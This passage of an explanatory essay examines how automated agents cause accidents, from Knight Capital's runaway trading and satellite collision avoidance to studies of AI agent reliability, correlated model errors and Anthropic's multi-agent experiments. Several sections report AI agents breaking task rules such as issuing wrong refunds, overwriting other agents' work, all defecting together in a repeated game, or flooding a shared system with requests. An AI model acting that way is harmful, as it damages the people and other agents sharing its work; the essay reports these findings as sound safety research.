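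Before the market opened, Knight received 212 customer orders that went to the eighth server, which then kept sending small orders for each one without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't wanted to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't wanted to sell. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

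Knight's staff had time to prevent it. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within the first second. Knight's monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

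A clerk who misread 212 orders could have done some damage in 45 minutes, but could not have made 4 million trades, as Knight's system did. The SEC says of automated trading in general that, without proper controls, speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Knight had no program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. A more intelligent program might have noticed that they no longer matched, and even a very simple one would have.

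### What a pause can and can't do

A trading pause stops the fast agents until the slow ones catch up. After the flash crash, CME called for every market to adopt pauses like its own and for share and futures markets to use uniform price limits, according to a statement reprinted in *The CME response states in part* (2010). Different rules in linked markets cause problems because a program that values a fund from the shares in it can't do so properly when some of those shares have stopped trading.

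The record since then is mixed. Circuit breakers worked as intended on one day in August 2015, but they had to trip more than 1,000 times. Nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them. A pause is also too slow for some events. The five-second pause in May 2010 lasted more than three times as long as the longest event that Johnson's team counted. A breaker helps against a slide of several minutes, but it would have to trip almost at once to interrupt a crash that lasts one second.

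Circuit breakers triggered by price moves can miss errors like Knight's. Its trades were spread over 154 stocks, and the SEC lists 75 in which they helped move the price by more than 5 per cent. A limit on how much one firm may buy would have caught the error sooner than a limit on how far any one price may move. The equivalent for AI agents would be a cap on how many files an agent may change, or how much it may spend, before someone checks its work.

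### One broken car at an automated junction

Pausing a market is easier than stopping traffic because a halted order can't hit anything. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a junction with no traffic lights, where driverless cars reserve their way across, and then made one car malfunction to see what happened.

An approaching car radios its size, speed and expected arrival time to a computer at the junction. The computer divides the road surface into tiles and calculates which ones the car will occupy at each moment. If no other car has reserved those tiles for those moments, the computer confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. Cars cross without stopping and pass very close to each other.

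The cars have to ignore their sensors while crossing, because a planned near miss looks just like a collision about to happen. This makes the cars tightly coupled. If one stops dead, the others drive into it, and more cars keep arriving. Dresner and Stone measured how many cars crashed, on average, in the minute after one car broke down in heavy traffic.

| | 3 lanes in each direction | 6 lanes in each direction |
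|---|---|---|
| No safety features | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Junction stops accepting cars, but none receives a warning | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Junction stops accepting cars and all receive a warning | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Refusing new bookings was enough to cut the pile-up at the larger junction from 91 cars to about 3. The warning told cars to stay out if they could and to rely on their sensors again. When every car received it, Dresner and Stone found that over 60 per cent of incidents involved only the car they had broken. The warning mattered most in the first three seconds. Without it, the damage built up as fast as with no safety features until the first cars without bookings stopped short of the junction.

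The first idea was to make every car brake at once, but this proved less safe because cars that would have cleared the junction stopped in the middle of it and became obstacles. In the final design, a car already crossing brakes only if it predicts a collision.

If accidents today involve one car each, a cautious assumption, a junction whose accidents involve 3.2 cars is safer overall once accidents become about 70 per cent rarer. Without the safety features, they would have to become 99 per cent rarer. Dresner and Stone expect a reduction well beyond 70 per cent. They cite a report that attributes over 95 per cent of accidents to driver error. If those accidents disappeared and the remaining 5 per cent each involved 3.2 cars, the number of crashed cars would still fall by more than 80 per cent.

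This estimate is too generous. It assumes that driver error disappears with the driver, so Cummings's objection to the 94 per cent statistic applies in full, and it leaves out software faults. The simulation also assumes that the junction detects a crash immediately, and at ten cars a second, each second of delay lets ten more approach. The experiment does show that the same junction, with the same traffic and equally skilled cars, can have pile-ups of 91 cars or of 2, depending on how it responds to the first failure.

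### Satellites that dodge every week

Satellites can't stop or slow down. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, two of them typically approach each other at about 10 kilometres per second. Over the past decade, their speed has stayed the same while their number has grown and computers have taken over collision avoidance.

*Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes how satellites avoid collisions. Operators track their own satellites, publish the orbits and download everyone else's from the American space surveillance network. They calculate the chance of a collision for each pair of objects, and a satellite moves if the chance for its riskiest upcoming encounter exceeds a threshold. NASA uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, used 1 in 100,000 at the time.

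SpaceX (2026) reported to the American communications regulator that Starlink's threshold for avoidance manoeuvres is now a collision probability of 3 in 10 million. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 such manoeuvres, one every 76 seconds. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that the total over a full year exceeded 355,000, or more than 40 per satellite.

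A manoeuvre can remove only a very small risk of collision, so these 355,000 manoeuvres were not all narrow escapes. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres removed a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they prevented about 0.06 collisions. If each removed a risk of 1 in 10,000, they prevented about 21. The real figure depends on how risky the encounters were, which can't be worked out from the total. A stricter threshold also produces more manoeuvres from the same traffic, so a rising total doesn't prove that space is getting more dangerous. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding raised this difficulty about an earlier report.

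The CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock avoids the problem by estimating how long it would take, on average, for a possible collision to occur in low orbit if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. The values come from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* and, for May 2026, from *An Orbital House of Cards*. The last column is calculated from them using the formula for random encounters.

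| Date | Expected time to a possible collision | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The clock's absolute values are uncertain. The calculation treats any pass within 10 metres as a possible collision, because a satellite 30 metres long may be tumbling. With a distance of 4.8 metres, the figure for June 2025 becomes 23 days. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* reported that the researchers' first estimate was 2.8 days, which they soon decided was too short. The clock doesn't predict a runaway chain of collisions, which would take decades or longer to develop.

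The trend is more reliable, and it resembles what the encounter model predicts. From the end of 2018 to mid-2025, the number of active satellites rose about sixfold, from roughly 2,000 to 11,700. Encounters between satellites grow with the square of their number, so they should have risen about 34-fold. The clock's collision rate rose about 22-fold. One reason for the gap is that much of the earlier rate came from encounters with debris, which don't grow with the square of the number of satellites.

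Despite this growth, there has been no recent major collision between satellites, which *An Orbital House of Cards* attributes to active management. This is probably the best evidence that automatic avoidance can keep up with a steep rise in encounters. But an operator who loses control of a fleet now has days to recover, down from months in 2018.

Some failures could affect every operator at once. During the solar storm of May 2024, the upper atmosphere expanded and slowed the satellites, and nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days. Position estimates can be wrong by several kilometres in such conditions, so it is hard to tell whether a manoeuvre moves a satellite out of danger or into it. *An Orbital House of Cards* cites a study that found errors of up to 40 kilometres in satellites' predicted positions just after they had manoeuvred. If avoidance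 manoeuvres make a satellite's position harder to predict, other satellites may have to manoeuvre more as well.

Simple conventions settle which satellite moves in most of these encounters. Starlink usually moves and the other satellite stays on course. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that satellite often has the first chance to move, and Starlink acts later if the risk remains. Outside such agreements, SpaceX says, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months. This works while one operator is willing to make nearly all the maneuvers. If a second fleet of the same size were also programmed to move, the two would need a rule about which goes first.

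The main limit on safety here is a lack of shared information. SpaceX complains that some operators publish no predicted orbits, or publish physically impossible ones, and that many Chinese and Russian operators share neither orbits nor contact details. In December 2025 a Chinese spacecraft passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, according to Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision*. Hugh Lewis, who studies space debris, told Pultarova that he expects a collision involving a working Starlink satellite.

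The official checks for newly launched satellites run every eight hours, during which a satellite orbits the Earth about five times. New satellites can take from a day to several weeks after launch to appear in the catalogue. Until then, a nearby satellite may lack the data to detect a collision risk, even if it could compute an avoidance manoeuvre in a microsecond.

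## Does reliability improve as fast as the work that agents are given?

AI agents get longer jobs as they improve, whereas dodging another satellite is a short job that computers repeat thousands of times. An owner who trusted last year's model with an hour of programming may give its successor a day's worth. A longer job has more steps at which the agent can make a mistake, including mistakes that damage another agent's work, so the better agent could have as many accidents per job as the one it replaced.

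### Surviving a long task

Engineers describe this problem with a failure rate, which is the chance per hour that a system fails, given that it has worked so far. If the rate h is constant, the chance of getting through t hours without a failure is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which S is one half. For any other success probability p,

horizon at p = horizon at 50% × ln(1/p) / ln 2

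A model with a horizon of 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability would therefore have a horizon of 5.2 hours at 80 per cent and only 14 minutes at 99 per cent. These horizons measure how long the work would take a skilled person. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which is about 40 per cent shorter than a constant failure rate would imply. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a similar gap in earlier models, whose 80 per cent horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

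The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed the constant rate as the simplest starting assumption. He withdrew it in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data used a more flexible curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a longer timescale but about the same k.

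The table shows what different curves imply for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. The last column uses the type of curve that METR fits, drawn through Mythos Preview's values at 50 and 80 per cent.

| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | Falling rate, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
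| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 4 minutes |

We can't tell from the data which curve is right at 99 per cent, and Ord calls horizons at that level deeply uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR still expects it to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, whose trends are very similar.

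The 16-hour estimate of the 50 per cent horizon is itself uncertain. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If the true figure is longer, the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is even wider.

The analysis behind the falling failure rate compares success on tasks of different lengths, and doesn't record when in a task an agent went wrong. A mixture of tasks that an agent can and can't do could produce the same curve, even if agents don't become more reliable as they get further into a task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner can learn not to give an agent the tasks it always fails, but can't avoid intermittent failures this way.

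### Tidy tasks and untidy ones

METR published results from a larger set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

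The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress may be slower at work than in tests. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that researchers prefer tasks a computer can mark, and that these tasks leave out much of the mess of real work. He points to OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, where the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had suggested.

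Avoiding interference with other agents is likely to be one of the untidy tasks. A test can check whether a coding agent's program runs, but it won't usually check whether the agent overwrote a file that someone else's agent needed. Developers can train agents to avoid such damage only if they can detect it.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

An agent's average success rate also doesn't show whether it behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

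Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and gave the tools a 20 per cent chance of failing. They then calculated twelve metrics.

| Property | What the metrics measure | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same result, types of action, order of actions and cost | Little improvement |
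| Robustness (3) | Whether success survives tool faults, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models already handle faults and formats well; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher on the tasks it gets right | Confidence matches better; telling good answers from bad improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | Fewer violations |

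An agent's consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of its runs on a task that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of all runs. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04. The first agent's owner knows which tasks to give it because its failures are predictable.

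Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but an overall score combining consistency, robustness and predictability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models tended to be more robust and safer, and their confidence better matched their success. But smaller models were often at least as consistent, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

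An agent that knows it is unsure can stop and ask, which helps avoid collisions. On the airline tasks, all the agents were overconfident. For most of them, dropping the answers they were least sure of worked no better than dropping answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't automatically bring reliability, but it doesn't show that accident rates have hardly fallen. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for consistency of results, so a model's score can drop when it starts to succeed some of the time. The overall score also leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately because an average could hide rare disasters. Safety, the property closest to an accident rate, improved. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

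The safety scores depend on another language model's judgement of what went wrong. Each task had a time limit of five or ten minutes, so the tests provide little evidence about week-long jobs. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up for each benchmark, did not test deliberate attacks, and left multi-agent systems to future work.

They also answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent, but they reply that current models are far from always right and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

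### Random errors and systematic ones

Whether an agent makes the same mistake each time also affects what kind of accident to expect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of AI models into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose two drones should each stop 10 metres from a landing pad. The first always stops 3 metres too close, so its mean squared error is 9, all from bias. The second stops correctly half the time and 6 metres too close the other half. Its average is also 3 metres out, but its mean squared error is 18, half from bias and half from variance. The study calls the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first drone and 50 per cent for the second.

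The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions and repairing real software. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To test this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the question's median were more incoherent than shorter ones, though they succeeded about as often. But when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a result of confusion rather than its cause.

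Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, errors became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to copy an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

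Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would fit Perrow's description of small, odd failures that baffle the people in charge.

However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the amount of random error falls. If total error falls from 100 to 10 while this share doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, random error still falls from 30 to 6. The study therefore predicts what kind of failures will remain, but not how many.

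The models date from 2025, and nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues doubt that their tasks involved badly specified goals, and they worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. A pricing program trained only to maximise profit might keep prices high very consistently. The prediction of industrial accidents is therefore weakest for agents whose goals conflict.

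If most errors are random, averaging several answers is a partial remedy. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. However, an agent can't average several attempts at landing a drone or deleting a file that has no backup. A second agent can catch a random error before it takes effect, but it can't as easily catch an error that both agents share.

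### How much testing can prove

To know whether agents are reliable enough, people have to measure rare failures. If an agent's chance of failing each task is p, its chance of completing n test tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, an owner can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure.

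Reliability tests for AI agents are much smaller than that. One test runs 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. Even if every run succeeded, this would only show a failure rate below about 2.3 per cent, and repeating a task provides less evidence than testing a new one. METR does about 1,000 runs for each model, enough to show a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent if no runs failed.

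A test with many marking mistakes would also make a perfect agent look unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that such testing is infeasible. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes the programs fail independently, and establishing that would also require an infeasible amount of testing.

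Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that before testing, someone considers every failure rate equally plausible, and that the system then runs for T hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support only even odds of another thousand. Someone with good reasons to trust the design could start from a more favourable assumption, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the test.

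In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20 per cent would require nearly 100 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

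Large fleets have since shortened these times, and less serious crashes happen often enough for Waymo to compare its rate with human drivers'. But collisions between agents should be measured against how often the agents meet, and a fleet could drive a billion miles and hardly ever meet a rival's driverless car at a junction.

Software agents are easier to test because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a simulated encounter takes a minute, 1,000 copies could complete three million in about two days. But the result is only as reliable as the simulation, and it applies only to the versions tested, so a new model or a change to one of the agents it meets weakens the evidence. Week-long jobs are harder to test because somebody may also have to read the results.

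Engineers can avoid part of the problem by putting a simple guard around a complicated agent. For instance, a program that blocks the agent from deleting files outside one folder may be short enough to check line by line. The engineers then don't need to show that the agent would never try to delete those files. A guard like this can't prevent harm done inside the folder, or harm that nobody thought to forbid.

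### Where the gains go

Even if agents become much more reliable, their owners decide how to use the improvement. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people work with machines, argue that people run every system near the limit of its capacity, so they turn any improvement into more work or a faster pace. They call this the "law of stretched systems."

The table uses the survival formula to illustrate the possible effect. It compares an old agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour to a new one with a horizon of 16 hours, assuming each has a constant failure rate.

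| | Old agent, 1-hour tasks | New agent, 1-hour tasks | New agent, 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a task fails | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Failed tasks per 100 hours of work | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Hours of work in failed tasks, per 100 | 50 | 4 | 50 |

If the owner keeps to one-hour tasks, the new agent fails about one-twelfth as often. If the owner lengthens the tasks to match the new agent's horizon, the chance of failure per task returns to 50 per cent. The agent still fails far less often per hour of work, but each failure spoils more work. If the owner also gives the new agent 16 times as much work in total, as many tasks fail as before.

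The 50 and 80 per cent time horizons have both grown, so models now succeed more often on tasks of a fixed length (the table's middle column). Tasks at the edge of a model's ability are by definition as risky as ever (the last column). Published time horizons don't show which of these two kinds of task owners assign.

Drivers sometimes do something similar, which researchers call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American safety standards had saved people inside cars but not reduced total deaths, because protected drivers took more risks and more pedestrians died. Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and that drivers of the taxis with anti-lock brakes had started to drive more aggressively.

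Other safety measures have kept most of their benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat-belt laws found that belts reduced deaths, and it found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless. Airlines multiplied their flying hours after 1970, but the number of mid-air collisions still fell. The law of stretched systems describes a common pressure to use improvements to do more, but it doesn't imply that this will cancel the whole safety gain.

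The difference may depend partly on what people notice. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working, but they don't notice a seat belt doing anything until they crash. Owners of AI agents see every day how much work the agents do and how often they succeed, but may wait months to see a rare, expensive accident. Because average success has risen quickly, owners are likely to assign longer tasks before anyone has enough evidence about the rare failures.

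An owner could resist this by setting a maximum failure rate first and then choosing tasks short enough to meet it. At 99 per cent reliability, the curves for Mythos Preview would allow between 50 seconds and 14 minutes of work before a check. Few owners would accept such a short limit for all their work, but they could apply it only to steps they can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting another agent's files.

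## Do agents fail independently or all at once?

A second agent that checks every payment or deletion helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Similarly, two drones on a collision course act as each other's backup, since they collide only if both fail to move out of the way.

### How a shared cause weakens a backup

Suppose two drones each fail to notice the other in one encounter in 1,000. If the failures are independent, meaning one drone's failure makes the other's no more likely, both will fail in one encounter in a million. But the drones may run the same program, and fog that blinds one camera will also blind the other. When one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together, it is called a common-cause failure.

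Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that strike every copy at once, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| β | Two drones, p = 1 in 1,000 | Three drones, p = 1 in 1,000 | Two drones, p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
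| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

When β is 10 per cent, both drones fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and adding a third drone hardly helps. Making each drone ten times more reliable cuts joint failures by a factor of 100 if failures are independent, but only by a factor of ten if β stays at 10 per cent. Shared causes account for most joint failures once β is larger than p, so as agents become more reliable, a smaller shared fraction is enough to make the backup much less useful.

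It is reasonable to assume that parts that wear out fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion doesn't follow for software, whose failures come from design faults, which are in every copy from the start.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a program share its faults, but separately written programs might not. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst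 was right 99 per cent of the time.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other programs recognised three points as lying on a straight line when the angle they formed was 0 degrees, but not when it was 180. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. A difficult problem can lead people to make the same mistakes even if they never meet.

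Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of the multi-version method, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and tested the programs too little. In their own experiment, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs can fail on the same input without having the same fault, as many of theirs did. They found no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics did test for independence, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it.

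Extra versions of a program still help when they share some failures. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote, about 17 times lower. Based on the programs' individual failure counts, voting would have cut the rate by a factor of about 600 if they had failed independently.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents running 23 language models in five coding tools, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs.

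Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Using a different coding tool made little difference. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same tool, 65 per cent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of pairs from different tools.

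Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful despite the shared faults. However, more than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can outvote a bad one. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake the majority makes. The experiment also covers only one problem, which researchers have discussed for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

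### When a whole fleet has the same fault

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 vehicles with the affected software and estimates that all of them had the defect.

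Because the cars ran identical software, the first collision with the pickup was a strong warning of the second, but the warning was useful only if it reached the other cars within minutes. If a human driver had hit the pickup, the police would have learned little about whether the next driver would too.

Agents that share a fault can fail all at once, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any day. On average, one car gets stuck each day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, six or more cars get stuck on about one day in 1,700, so a small rescue team is enough. If every failure has the same cause, all 1,000 cars get stuck on about one day in 1,000, and none get stuck on the other days.

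Agents came closer to failing all at once in San Francisco in December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but groups of them stood still at junctions, as Jacobs reported in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, says that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. The remote staff who normally help stuck cars were overloaded. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand.

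A few months later, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan because of what the police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The police reported no injuries, but when many cars stop at the same time on a fast road, many other drivers suddenly have to avoid them.

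### The same choice at the same time

Agents can also interfere with each other without a software fault if they all make a choice that works only when few make it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases of this involving copies of its Claude models.

In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. The name would have been safe for any agent working alone. If the 30 agents had picked at random from 1,000 equally good names, the chance of at least two choosing the same one would have been about one in three.

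Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do. They could talk to each other, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once, which lowered their total reward.

The heaviest congestion occurred when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Retrying quickly makes sense for one agent if the others wait, but here they all retried quickly.

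Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. The post mostly gives striking examples without saying how often they occurred, so it shows that this failure mode exists but can't be used to estimate an accident rate.

### Whether different language models make different mistakes

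Two good models usually agree because both are right, so researchers measure how often they agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

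Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models that judged which of two answers was better. It measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

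For two agents that each fail with probability p, a correlation of ρ gives

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

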